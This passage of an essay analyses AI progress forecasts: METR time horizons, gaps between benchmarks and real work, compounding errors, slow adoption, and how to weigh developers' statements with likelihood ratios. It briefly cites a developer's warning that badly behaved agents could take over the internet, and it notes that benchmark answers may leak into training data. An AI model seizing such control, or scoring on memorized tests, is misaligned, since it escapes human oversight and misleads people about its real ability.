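A time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes about half the time, applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured. By March 2025, the best agents had a horizon of about an hour on programming tasks, and Weil's forecast looked safe because booking a restaurant takes a person five minutes. But METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly, while horizons for mathematics are about as long as for software. For a model like GPT-5, with a software horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that would mean a horizon of about 1.4 to 3.4 minutes for using a computer by sight, and an agent at that level will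 often get stuck on a drop-down menu.

Epoch AI raised a similar puzzle about email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet agents with hour-long horizons have not taken over writing them. People may be underusing AI, but Epoch AI looked for more fundamental reasons in the systems' capabilities.

For much office work, a task's length may not be a good guide to whether an agent can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a team led by Matthias Mertens that found only a weak link between how long a task takes a human and whether AI succeeds at it, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI similarly noticed that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a model could complete it.

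Because of how developers train models, the models do better on benchmarks than on real work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for each success. This works best when a program can check the result, and benchmarks need the same kind of check. METR points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training task. It is therefore hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real performance, because it would have to be more realistic than the developers' training tasks. Judgment is difficult to train this way, and models did much worse on METR's tests of judgment in November.

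Some work that passes a benchmark would also be rejected in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note reporting that many code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be merged into the project's main code. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the program, which automated tests rarely check.

These differences explain Weil's miss well and much of Altman's, but little of Amodei's, because agents were writing production code at Anthropic, though not 90% of it by the time he predicted.

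### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantified the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of agents. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

He compared these lengths with what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one can estimate a newer model's horizon from its index score. The estimates were about 8.8 hours at OpenAI and 6.2 hours at Google, which were 33 and 41 times as long as the real figures. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

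Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for unsolvable requests and faulty tools, which can make a large difference. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the possible ones will have a measured success rate of 72%. On the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October figures, the task length at a 72% success rate is almost twice the length at 80%. Naam describes only the OpenAI number as adjusted, so OpenAI's and Google's figures may not be directly comparable. Google has published data for only one period.

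The factor of 33 includes differences unrelated to the agents' capabilities. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert could be up to 10 times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. On METR's own programming jobs, experts were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers.

The choice of an 80% success rate also widens the gap. At 50%, the horizon calculated from OpenAI's October data was 2.2 hours, compared with roughly 40 hours for the best models on METR's new suite. That is a factor of 18. The table shows how much of the gap at OpenAI remains after allowing for the speed of experts:

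| How much faster the expert is | Gap at 80% success | Gap at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 33 times | 18 times |
| 5 times | 6.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 times | 1.8 times | None |

The right row depends on whom OpenAI had in mind when it estimated how long its tasks would take a person. The first row applies if it meant a newcomer to the code, and one of the lower rows applies if it meant a researcher who already knows it.

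Task selection could widen or narrow the gap. Benchmark designers leave out work that a program cannot grade, which makes agents look better than they are. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they may keep quick, easy jobs for themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them, which would make agents look worse than they are. But researchers also avoid delegating work they expect agents to fail at, and agents still fail at most tasks involving inference code. Nobody has published enough data to tell which effect is larger.

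Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. From March to October, a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by a factor of 3.9. By the earlier calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew by a factor of about 1.3, so the gap tripled. Its 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, so that gap widened by only half. Naam is probably right that the gap is growing, but the estimated rate depends heavily on the success rate used, and the 80% figures are less reliable.

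If the gap stopped growing, it would amount to a delay of about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Agents can also be very useful before they catch up. If an agent has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, a programmer who divides a feature into small pieces can have the agent write nearly all of it. This helps explain how AI's share of code grew so large while longer delegated tasks kept failing.

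Naam calls METR's staff competent and honest, and he criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. His argument therefore rests on two of the three leading companies and leaves out Anthropic, where METR found that AI was accelerating research.

### Objections to METR's measurements

Naam concedes that the benchmark may be correct about the tasks it contains. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He begins with the differences METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and resources are rarely scarce. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

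That result describes models from early 2025 or earlier, the best of which had a horizon of about an hour. It was a good reason to doubt Altman's forecast at the time, but agents have since solved many of METR's longest tasks.

Witkin also suspects that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Most of the original suite's longer tasks came from a collection called HCAST. He identified 35 of its 46 task families in METR's files and found public solutions for 11 of them. The tasks in another 10 were themselves public. A model that has memorized a solution will do better on the benchmark than at work, which would make forecasts based on the benchmark too high. But memorized answers could explain the steady growth only if each generation of models benefited from them more than the last.

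His harshest criticism is of the human times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the engineers had to pass a test in the relevant field, so they were qualified, though still few and unrepresentative.

METR paid the engineers by the hour, and Witkin argues that this rewarded slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, which complicates his argument. Suppose an engineer earns $80 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average. If she succeeds in two hours, she gets $160 in wages and an $80 bonus, or $240 in total. If she takes three hours, she gets $320. But if she finishes first, in an hour and a half, she gets $360, because the fastest engineer earns another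 $160. So an engineer with a good chance of being fastest should hurry, while one who expects to lose has a reason to take her time.

If the human times are too long, the horizons are too, and Witkin's point would explain another part of Naam's gap. But if all the times were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same.

Small numbers of tasks also make individual estimates unstable. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four, so its horizon of 59 minutes depended on how the curve averaged the two results. A METR employee, speaking for himself, replied that many other curves give the same exponential trend. He attributes the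 trend to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rising at a steady rate.

By 2026 the problem had moved to longer tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Some of the difference between Cotra's forecast of 24 hours and METR's estimate of 40 may therefore be noise.

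### Equal multiples are not equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty, using its results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of length with a curve that could bend:

logit(p) = α − β × f(log2 t)

p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the model's ability, and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and the data determine its shape. A fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and related tasks resemble one another.

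To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of.

The curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For several older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

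This has little bearing on the missed forecasts in the table. The best models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, and the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential trend. The method does not use release dates to fit the curves, so it cannot have created the trend.

The finding matters more for forecasts that extend the trend to tasks of weeks or months. The longest tasks in the analyzed version of METR's suite took about 30 hours, and the curve could flatten or steepen beyond that. If month-long tasks were only slightly harder than week-long ones, a small improvement could take a model from one to the other, and the chart would show a sudden jump. If they were much harder, the horizon might stall while the models kept improving.

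### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more in longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905).

In the table, the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs some share of those mistakes:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
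|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 50% | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that learns to repair nine mistakes in ten can handle tasks ten times as long, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. Someone watching it work might notice only a modest improvement. This may be one reason forecasters underestimated time horizons.

The simple model assumes that an agent has the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. An agent with an even chance of completing a one-hour task would then succeed on 80% of 19-minute tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six, and OpenAI's October data imply about eight. Real success rates therefore fall more slowly with task length than they would if errors simply compounded.

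Repairs could explain this pattern if agents that get through the early steps have a good plan and rarely fail later. But the pattern could also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a time-horizon curve cannot distinguish these explanations. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each one-hour task has the same horizon as one that always completes half of those tasks and never completes the rest. Distinguishing the explanations requires repeated attempts at the same task.

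METR's data include such repeats, and the results look more like the second agent's. Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts to be all successes or all failures if every attempt were independent and its chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. The actual share was 83%.

Because these errors aren't random, someone who uses an agent at work can learn which jobs to give it, but trying again will seldom help when it fails. Weil's promise was especially vulnerable to such errors because it covered a wide range of chores. When a new model gains a missing skill, though, it can begin to succeed at a whole group of tasks at once.

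Many uses also require far more than 80% reliability. The task length at any success rate p follows from the formula that METR gives:

length = h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, β is about 0.86. The formula then gives horizons of 31 minutes at 95% success and less than five minutes at 99%. These figures are extrapolations, and a few failures on easy tasks could change them greatly. Marcus objects that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

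### Organizations absorb agents slowly

A capable agent may still not save time. In METR's randomized trials, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with the AI models of early 2025 than without AI. Altman, Weil and Amodei all made their forecasts in early 2025.

By February 2026, METR's newer data suggested that more recent models were speeding developers up materially. METR could no longer tell by how much, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks and 50% on four others. If a developer withholds those four because she does not want to risk having to do them without AI, the trial shows a saving of 10%, but the average across all ten tasks is 26%.

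Agents also changed how developers worked. A developer might have agents work on three tasks at once, each of which would take an hour and a half by hand, and finish all three in two hours. Each task appears to take a third longer than it would by hand, but she has done four and a half hours' work in two. METR is changing the design of its trials and exploring other methods, including automated analysis of agents' session records.

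The change from slower to faster within about a year suggests that some of the early forecasts were premature rather than wrong about what agents would do. But speeding up programmers does not necessarily speed up the company. At Meta, changes to internal platforms rose six times as much in percentage terms as changes that reached users. At Anthropic, agents spent most of their session time waiting for people.

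Slow absorption explains why the material change in output that Altman forecast stayed mostly within programming, and it explains much of Meta's trouble. It also fits the wide gap between Anthropic and other employers in the share of code written by AI, since most programmers used agents weekly but AI wrote less than half of their code.

Revenue is the main evidence against this explanation. Customers spent about twice as much on the leading AI companies' products in 2025 as survey respondents had expected, which hardly suggests reluctance. High revenue is still compatible with slow adoption, because a company can buy agents for all its programmers in a week but may need a year to change how it tests and releases software. Forecasters who expected slow adoption would have been right about how quickly companies changed these processes but badly wrong about how quickly they bought agents.

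### Wording that turns a miss into a hit

Loose wording can hide a forecast's failure and the reason for it, though it doesn't cause the failure. Amodei's 90% could be read in at least four ways. If four readings each had an independent 40% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one did would be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). Real readings overlap, which lowers that chance, but a speaker who picks the reading afterwards will still make his forecast look better than it was.

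OpenAI gained the same advantage by leaving the definition of its research intern until later.

Clear forecasts can still be wrong. Weil said exactly which chores he meant and didn't hedge, and respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave exact percentages. Their mistakes are more useful than Altman's hedge because we can see how far off they were and ask why.

### Accelerations that came later or elsewhere

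Several forecasts were too high because they assumed that progress would soon speed up. The arguments Greenblatt had found compelling for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 assumed that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get their largest training runs to work well. Developers did scale up, but the horizon's doubling time fell only from around 185 days in 2024 to about 135. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model with a published horizon above eight hours, in February 2026, six months late.

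AI 2027's published curve required a bigger jump. In the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the commenter β-redex noted that the curve's 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. To catch up, the horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months, or about once every six weeks.

Meta's executives made a similar assumption about early 2026. The acceleration they hoped for may have been happening at Anthropic at the time, largely in models that Meta could not use.

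The evidence doesn't show that these forecasters understood the mechanism and only got the date wrong. Causes other than AI may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, and Epoch AI's public index shows no such acceleration since late 2024. An acceleration at one company is also weak support for a forecast about agents everywhere.

### What the high misses and the low misses share

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd himself. AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd writes that reading their "six months"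 as six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei's 90% forecast fits that range, since he predicted six months and reaching 90% took 14 to 18 months for Anthropic's merged code.

Todd and Naam seem to disagree because they address different questions. Todd is asking whether people foresaw how fast AI would improve, while Naam is asking how much of a researcher's work it can do. Most of the forecasts that were too high concern Naam's question. Altman, Weil and Meta's executives expected agents to take over varied work within a year. For that to happen, agents had to use unfamiliar software and be highly reliable, and colleagues had to change their habits. All of these forecasters had seen agents do well at programming first, and they had no measurements to show how far behind agents were at other work. AI 2027 also overestimated research uplift at the start, because nobody had measured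 it well.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is an exception, since it was too high on a well-defined programming test. A percentage score cannot keep growing exponentially, and errors in a test can put the maximum below 100%. Lee gives the example of MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark. About 6.5% of its questions contain mistakes, so models cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Similar progress looks much larger on a time-horizon chart. According to a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice as long.

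The forecasts that were too low were mostly for quantities with plenty of room to grow, such as revenue, horizons and scores on difficult new tests. Forecasters tended to rely on an older, slower trend or expect growth to level off. In April 2026, Lee calculated that a doubling time of six or seven months would bring week-long tasks in 2027, but METR reported them in November 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted several curves to METR's chart in early 2026 and predicted that growth would soon slow. The next model released was well above their forecast. Growth must slow eventually, but the team could not reliably tell when from the shape of the curve so far.

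## How much a developer's statement should move a forecast

A developer who has missed one forecast can still be worth listening to about later progress. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true 8 to 12 months late, even for code merged at his own company, Anthropic. Eighteen months after making it, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. Two months later, METR's investigation broadly supported this claim, at least for Anthropic, although METR dated the change to October 2025.

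### What developers know and what they gain

Developers work with their models for months before the public sees them. They know how much computing power the next training run will use, which experiments failed and how often their staff have to step in when an agent is failing. Almost no one outside a lab can directly observe how much AI speeds up research there.

Developers also gain a great deal if people believe them. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Each extra dollar on the share price was therefore worth about $956 million to the company. Investors react to what a company tells them. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5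 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed some financial details.

Recruits more readily accept shares as pay if they expect the company to win, and customers prefer a supplier they expect to stay ahead. Regulators matter too. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI* cites Conrad Stosz, a former leader of the US government's center for AI standards, as saying that AI companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors themselves.

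Even with a motive to exaggerate, an insider knows more than an impartial outsider. To decide how much weight to give an insider's statement, a listener has to estimate how differently the insider would have spoken if the facts had been different.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be verified. It carries little information when the speaker would send it whether or not it was true. How much it can carry depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything, while talk between complete opponents conveys no information.

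The interests of developers and forecasters partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that, in such cases, the speaker in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

Suppose a developer knows when its agent will be ready. Outsiders know only that it will be ready within the next 20 months, with every date equally likely, and the developer wants them to guess two months too early. Announcing exact dates won't work, because the developer would always name a date two months early and outsiders would learn to add two months.

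A vaguer pair of messages does work. The developer says "soon" if the agent will be ready within 14 months and "later" if it won't. Outsiders who hear "soon" guess seven months, the middle of that range, and those who hear "later" guess 17. If the true date is 14 months away, the developer wants them to guess 12. That is five months from either of their guesses, so the developer gains nothing by switching messages. The unwelcome message, "later", is more precise because it covers only six months, while "soon" covers 14. If the developer wanted outsiders to guess at least five months too early, they could not believe any message.

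Most real statements are not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a scale and, at the other, verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. An executive's interview is close to cheap talk. METR's report on Anthropic is closer to verifiable disclosure, because the company could redact evidence but not change METR's conclusions.

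### From a statement to a probability

The likelihood ratio puts a number on all this. It is the probability that a company would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would make it if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

The numbers in the following examples are invented. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company's agents will handle most expense claims by next year, and the company then announces that they will. She thinks the company would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64 and her probability from 30% to about 39%.

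The result depends heavily on how freely the company boasts:

| Chance of the boast if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 79% |

When a company usually boasts, the forecaster can learn more from its silence than from a boast. With the original numbers, the probability of silence is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so silence lowers her probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 10%.

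Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is behind its plan, and then an executive admits a delay. She expects such an admission with probability 0.2 if the company is behind and 0.02 if it isn't. The admission is ten times as likely if the company is behind, so her estimate rises from 50% to about 91%. The update depends only on this ratio, so it doesn't matter that an admission was unlikely in both cases.

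The 91% applies only to the claim that the speaker's own company is behind plan, so estimating whether agents everywhere have slowed down takes another step. Suppose a company would be behind plan with probability 0.6 in a general slowdown and 0.4 otherwise, since many plans are too ambitious anyway. An admission then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128 in a slowdown and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.092 without one. The ratio of the two is 1.4, which raises a 50% probability of a general slowdown to only 58%. Zuckerberg's admission at Meta should move a forecast about agents in general by about this much.

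Repeated statements should not each count in full. Three independent boasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 30% forecast to 59%, but three executives reacting to the same news provide little more evidence than one. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that none of them named a rate of progress and that endorsing the essay required no sacrifice.

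### Warnings of fast progress

A warning that AI is advancing dangerously fast can help or hurt the speaker, whereas a boast helps and an admission usually hurts. The warning makes the product look powerful to investors, but it may also frighten customers and invite regulation. In his essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed independent evaluators inside each lab, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

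Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the US housing crash, called appeals to slow AI down "self-serving". Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* lists his four reasons. He thinks chatbots will never become artificial general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow down. He also argues that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from rivals that are catching up, that talk of dangerous power is good publicity before a share sale, and that an unavoidable slowdown looks better if the companies present it as a choice.

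Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion but believes Amodei's concern is genuine. He thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) adds that the executives spoke up only after warnings from a researcher who had quit Anthropic went viral.

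The case for sincerity is also strong. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* notes that Anthropic had warned of catastrophic risks for years. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". That decision would be odd if the warnings were meant to sell shares, though Burry's fourth reason would explain it. The New Indian Express questions the theory that Anthropic wanted friendly regulation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company that March. Amodei also wrote his essay while METR was examining Anthropic's records, so announcing an invented acceleration would have been risky.

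A forecaster who can't tell whether a company's warning is sincere or cynical can average the probabilities for the two cases. Suppose a sincere company would issue the warning with probability 0.6 if progress had sped up and 0.1 if it had not, while a cynical one would issue it with probability 0.6 either way. A warning from a company known to be sincere has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise her probability of a speedup from 30% to 72%. If she thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.35, or about 1.7, and her probability rises only to 42%.

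These calculations are about whether progress has sped up, not whether Amodei's remedy is a good one. His motives matter more in judging the remedy, because a company can report an acceleration accurately and still propose rules that suit it.

### What a prospectus adds

Legal liability makes a prospectus more reliable than an interview, but some parts, such as the risk factors, are of little use to a forecaster. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on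 share offerings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk, while including one does it little harm, so a listed risk may be remote.

Even a developer's apparent admission can contain no new information. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company as not expecting revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates". Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Growth at the same rate would bring in $229 billion in the first half of 2027, which hardly anyone expected.

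The financial figures are more useful because the company has to specify the period they cover. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. An executive could honestly multiply that by four and speak of $67 billion a year, even though revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the filing's accuracy, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover.

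Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, thinks Anthropic played down the danger for investors. He reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't otherwise slow down alone. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as necessary, without requiring that others slow down too. Anthropic decides how long is necessary, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

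### Honest insiders can be wrong too

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" in the 1970s for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. They traced it to an "inside view", in which people imagine the steps of their plan instead of asking how such plans usually turn out.

In a 1994 study, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students who were finishing their theses to predict how long they would take. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When people predicted how long others would take, they tended to overestimate.

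This research applies best to work that a developer controls, such as raising the share of its own code that AI writes. Amodei gave six months as the outer limit for this, and Anthropic took 14 to 18, or 2.3 to 3 times as long. The students took 1.6 times as long as they predicted. The research applies less well to forecasts about other companies' output, which depends on decisions the developer doesn't make. Outside forecasters have tended to expect too little from AI, which resembles the finding about observers, but they were mostly extending trends, so the cause may be different.

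Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind and uses their overruns to adjust the new estimate. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues examined 258 transport projects and found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and roads 20% more. British guidance based on this work told planners to add 40% to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg blames part of the overruns on promoters who knowingly understate costs to win approval. Developers seeking investment may have a similar motive.

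The same procedure can be used for AI, but with different percentages. Few of the dated statements developers have made are due, and a forecast about the share of code AI writes is a different kind of forecast from one about building an automated researcher. Conditions also change faster in AI than in railway building, so a company that was a year late with its 2025 models may be early with its 2027 models.

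*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. People who volunteer a date may also be unusually optimistic. In a 1970s survey, which the study appears to have counted as a single prediction, most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

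Even the people who know a field best can misjudge how fast it will progress. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its case studies. The conference's organizers, who founded AI as a field, had proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer.

These results are a good reason to distrust a developer's date for "powerful AI", since nobody has experience building such a system. They are much weaker evidence about a claim due within a year that the developer can check against its own records every month. A forecaster can still check whether a distant date keeps moving away. In March 2025 Amodei spoke of powerful AI in two to four years, and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 he thought it could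 be two years away. That would be January 2028, which is within his earlier range but later than the early 2027 date on Anthropic's website.

### Keeping a scored record

A written record is fairer than an impression. For each dated statement, a forecaster notes the exact words, the deadline, the measure and the probability that the wording implies, preferably before she knows the outcome. She has to include dull statements as well as famous ones, because people tend to remember spectacular misses. For Anthropic and Amodei, a short record could look like this:

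| Said | Claim | Due | Strength of wording | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | "I think", about 65% | Missed |
| March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | "May" | Did not happen |
| March 2025 | Powerful AI exists | End of March 2027 | "We expect" | Open |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI is two years away | January 2028 | "Could" | Open |
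| August 2026 | AI has not yet doubled research speed | Immediately | Firm | Right, or slightly too low |
| September 2026 | AI is advancing drastically faster | Immediately | Firm | Supported at Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Agents could take over the internet | September 2027 | "Could" | Open |
| November 2026 | Anthropic will pace its training | No date | Firm | Too vague to score |

The two claims that held up described what was already happening inside the company, and the two that failed were about the future. That fits the idea that developers describe the present more reliably than they predict the future, but four cases are too few to establish it.

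A short record also justifies only a modest correction. Even a perfectly calibrated speaker will miss 35% of the forecasts they make with 65% confidence. Suppose a forecaster initially expects half of a developer's dated forecasts to come true on time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen five out of ten do so. The developer then makes four forecasts, and one comes true. The raw success rate is 25%, but her estimate falls only to (5 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 43%. If 10 of 40 forecasts had come true, the raw rate would be the same, but her estimate would fall to (5 + 10) / (10 + 40) = 30%.

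### Which statements deserve the most weight

The ratios in the table are rough judgments, not measurements. Each one applies only to the claim that the statement directly concerns.

| Kind of statement | Example | Main reason for its weight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan or endorsement | Executives' support for Amodei's essay | Costs nothing and names no measure | About 1 |
| Standard risk warning | Risk factors in a prospectus | Lawyers include remote risks too | 1 to 1.2 |
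| Hedged prediction | Altman on agents in the workforce | No outcome can refute it | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Dated target | OpenAI's research intern | The company can define success later | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Dated forecast with a number | Amodei's 90% of code | A miss hurts the speaker's reputation | 1.5 to 2 |
| Company data with a published method | OpenAI's success rates by type of work | Includes unflattering results, but the company chooses what to publish | 2 to 4 |
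| Admission against interest | Zuckerberg on Meta's plans | Few companies admit a delay that isn't real | 3 to 10 |
| Internal data that outsiders have examined | METR's work at Anthropic | Independent judgment, but with redactions | 5 to 10 |
| Audited internal data | Annual revenue in a prospectus | Fixed definitions, outside checks and legal liability | 20 or more |

An individual statement can move up or down this list. A dated forecast deserves more weight if the speaker has published how he will measure the result, and an outside examination deserves less if the company can end it at will. Karpf warns that evaluators with desks at Anthropic and much lower pay than its staff would eventually apply for jobs there. The New Indian Express contrasts them with bank examiners, who work for the supervisor rather than the bank.

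No developer appears to have published audited figures on how much work its agents complete, so for now the strongest kind of evidence covers what customers pay for agents, not what the agents can do.

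## How to revise a timeline after a miss

How far to move a forecast's date after a miss depends on why the forecast failed, so forecasters shouldn't add a year by default.

### Four guesses in one date

A timeline for an agent milestone usually combines four guesses: the level (what agents can do now), the rate (how fast that grows), the threshold (how much capability the milestone requires), and the link from capability to use (how long people take to hand over the work once agents can do it).

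Suppose a forecaster predicts when agents will take over a firm's monthly accounts, which take a bookkeeper eight hours. She thinks that agents have a time horizon of one hour on such work, that it doubles every four months, that an eight-hour horizon is enough, and that the firm will switch immediately. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, so she forecasts 12 months. The switch happens after 16. Her next forecast is that agents will take over the annual accounts, a 64-hour job, after 24 months. An error in any one of her four guesses could explain the delay, but how she should revise the next forecast depends on which guess was wrong.

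| What was wrong | What she would find after 12 months | New date for the annual accounts |
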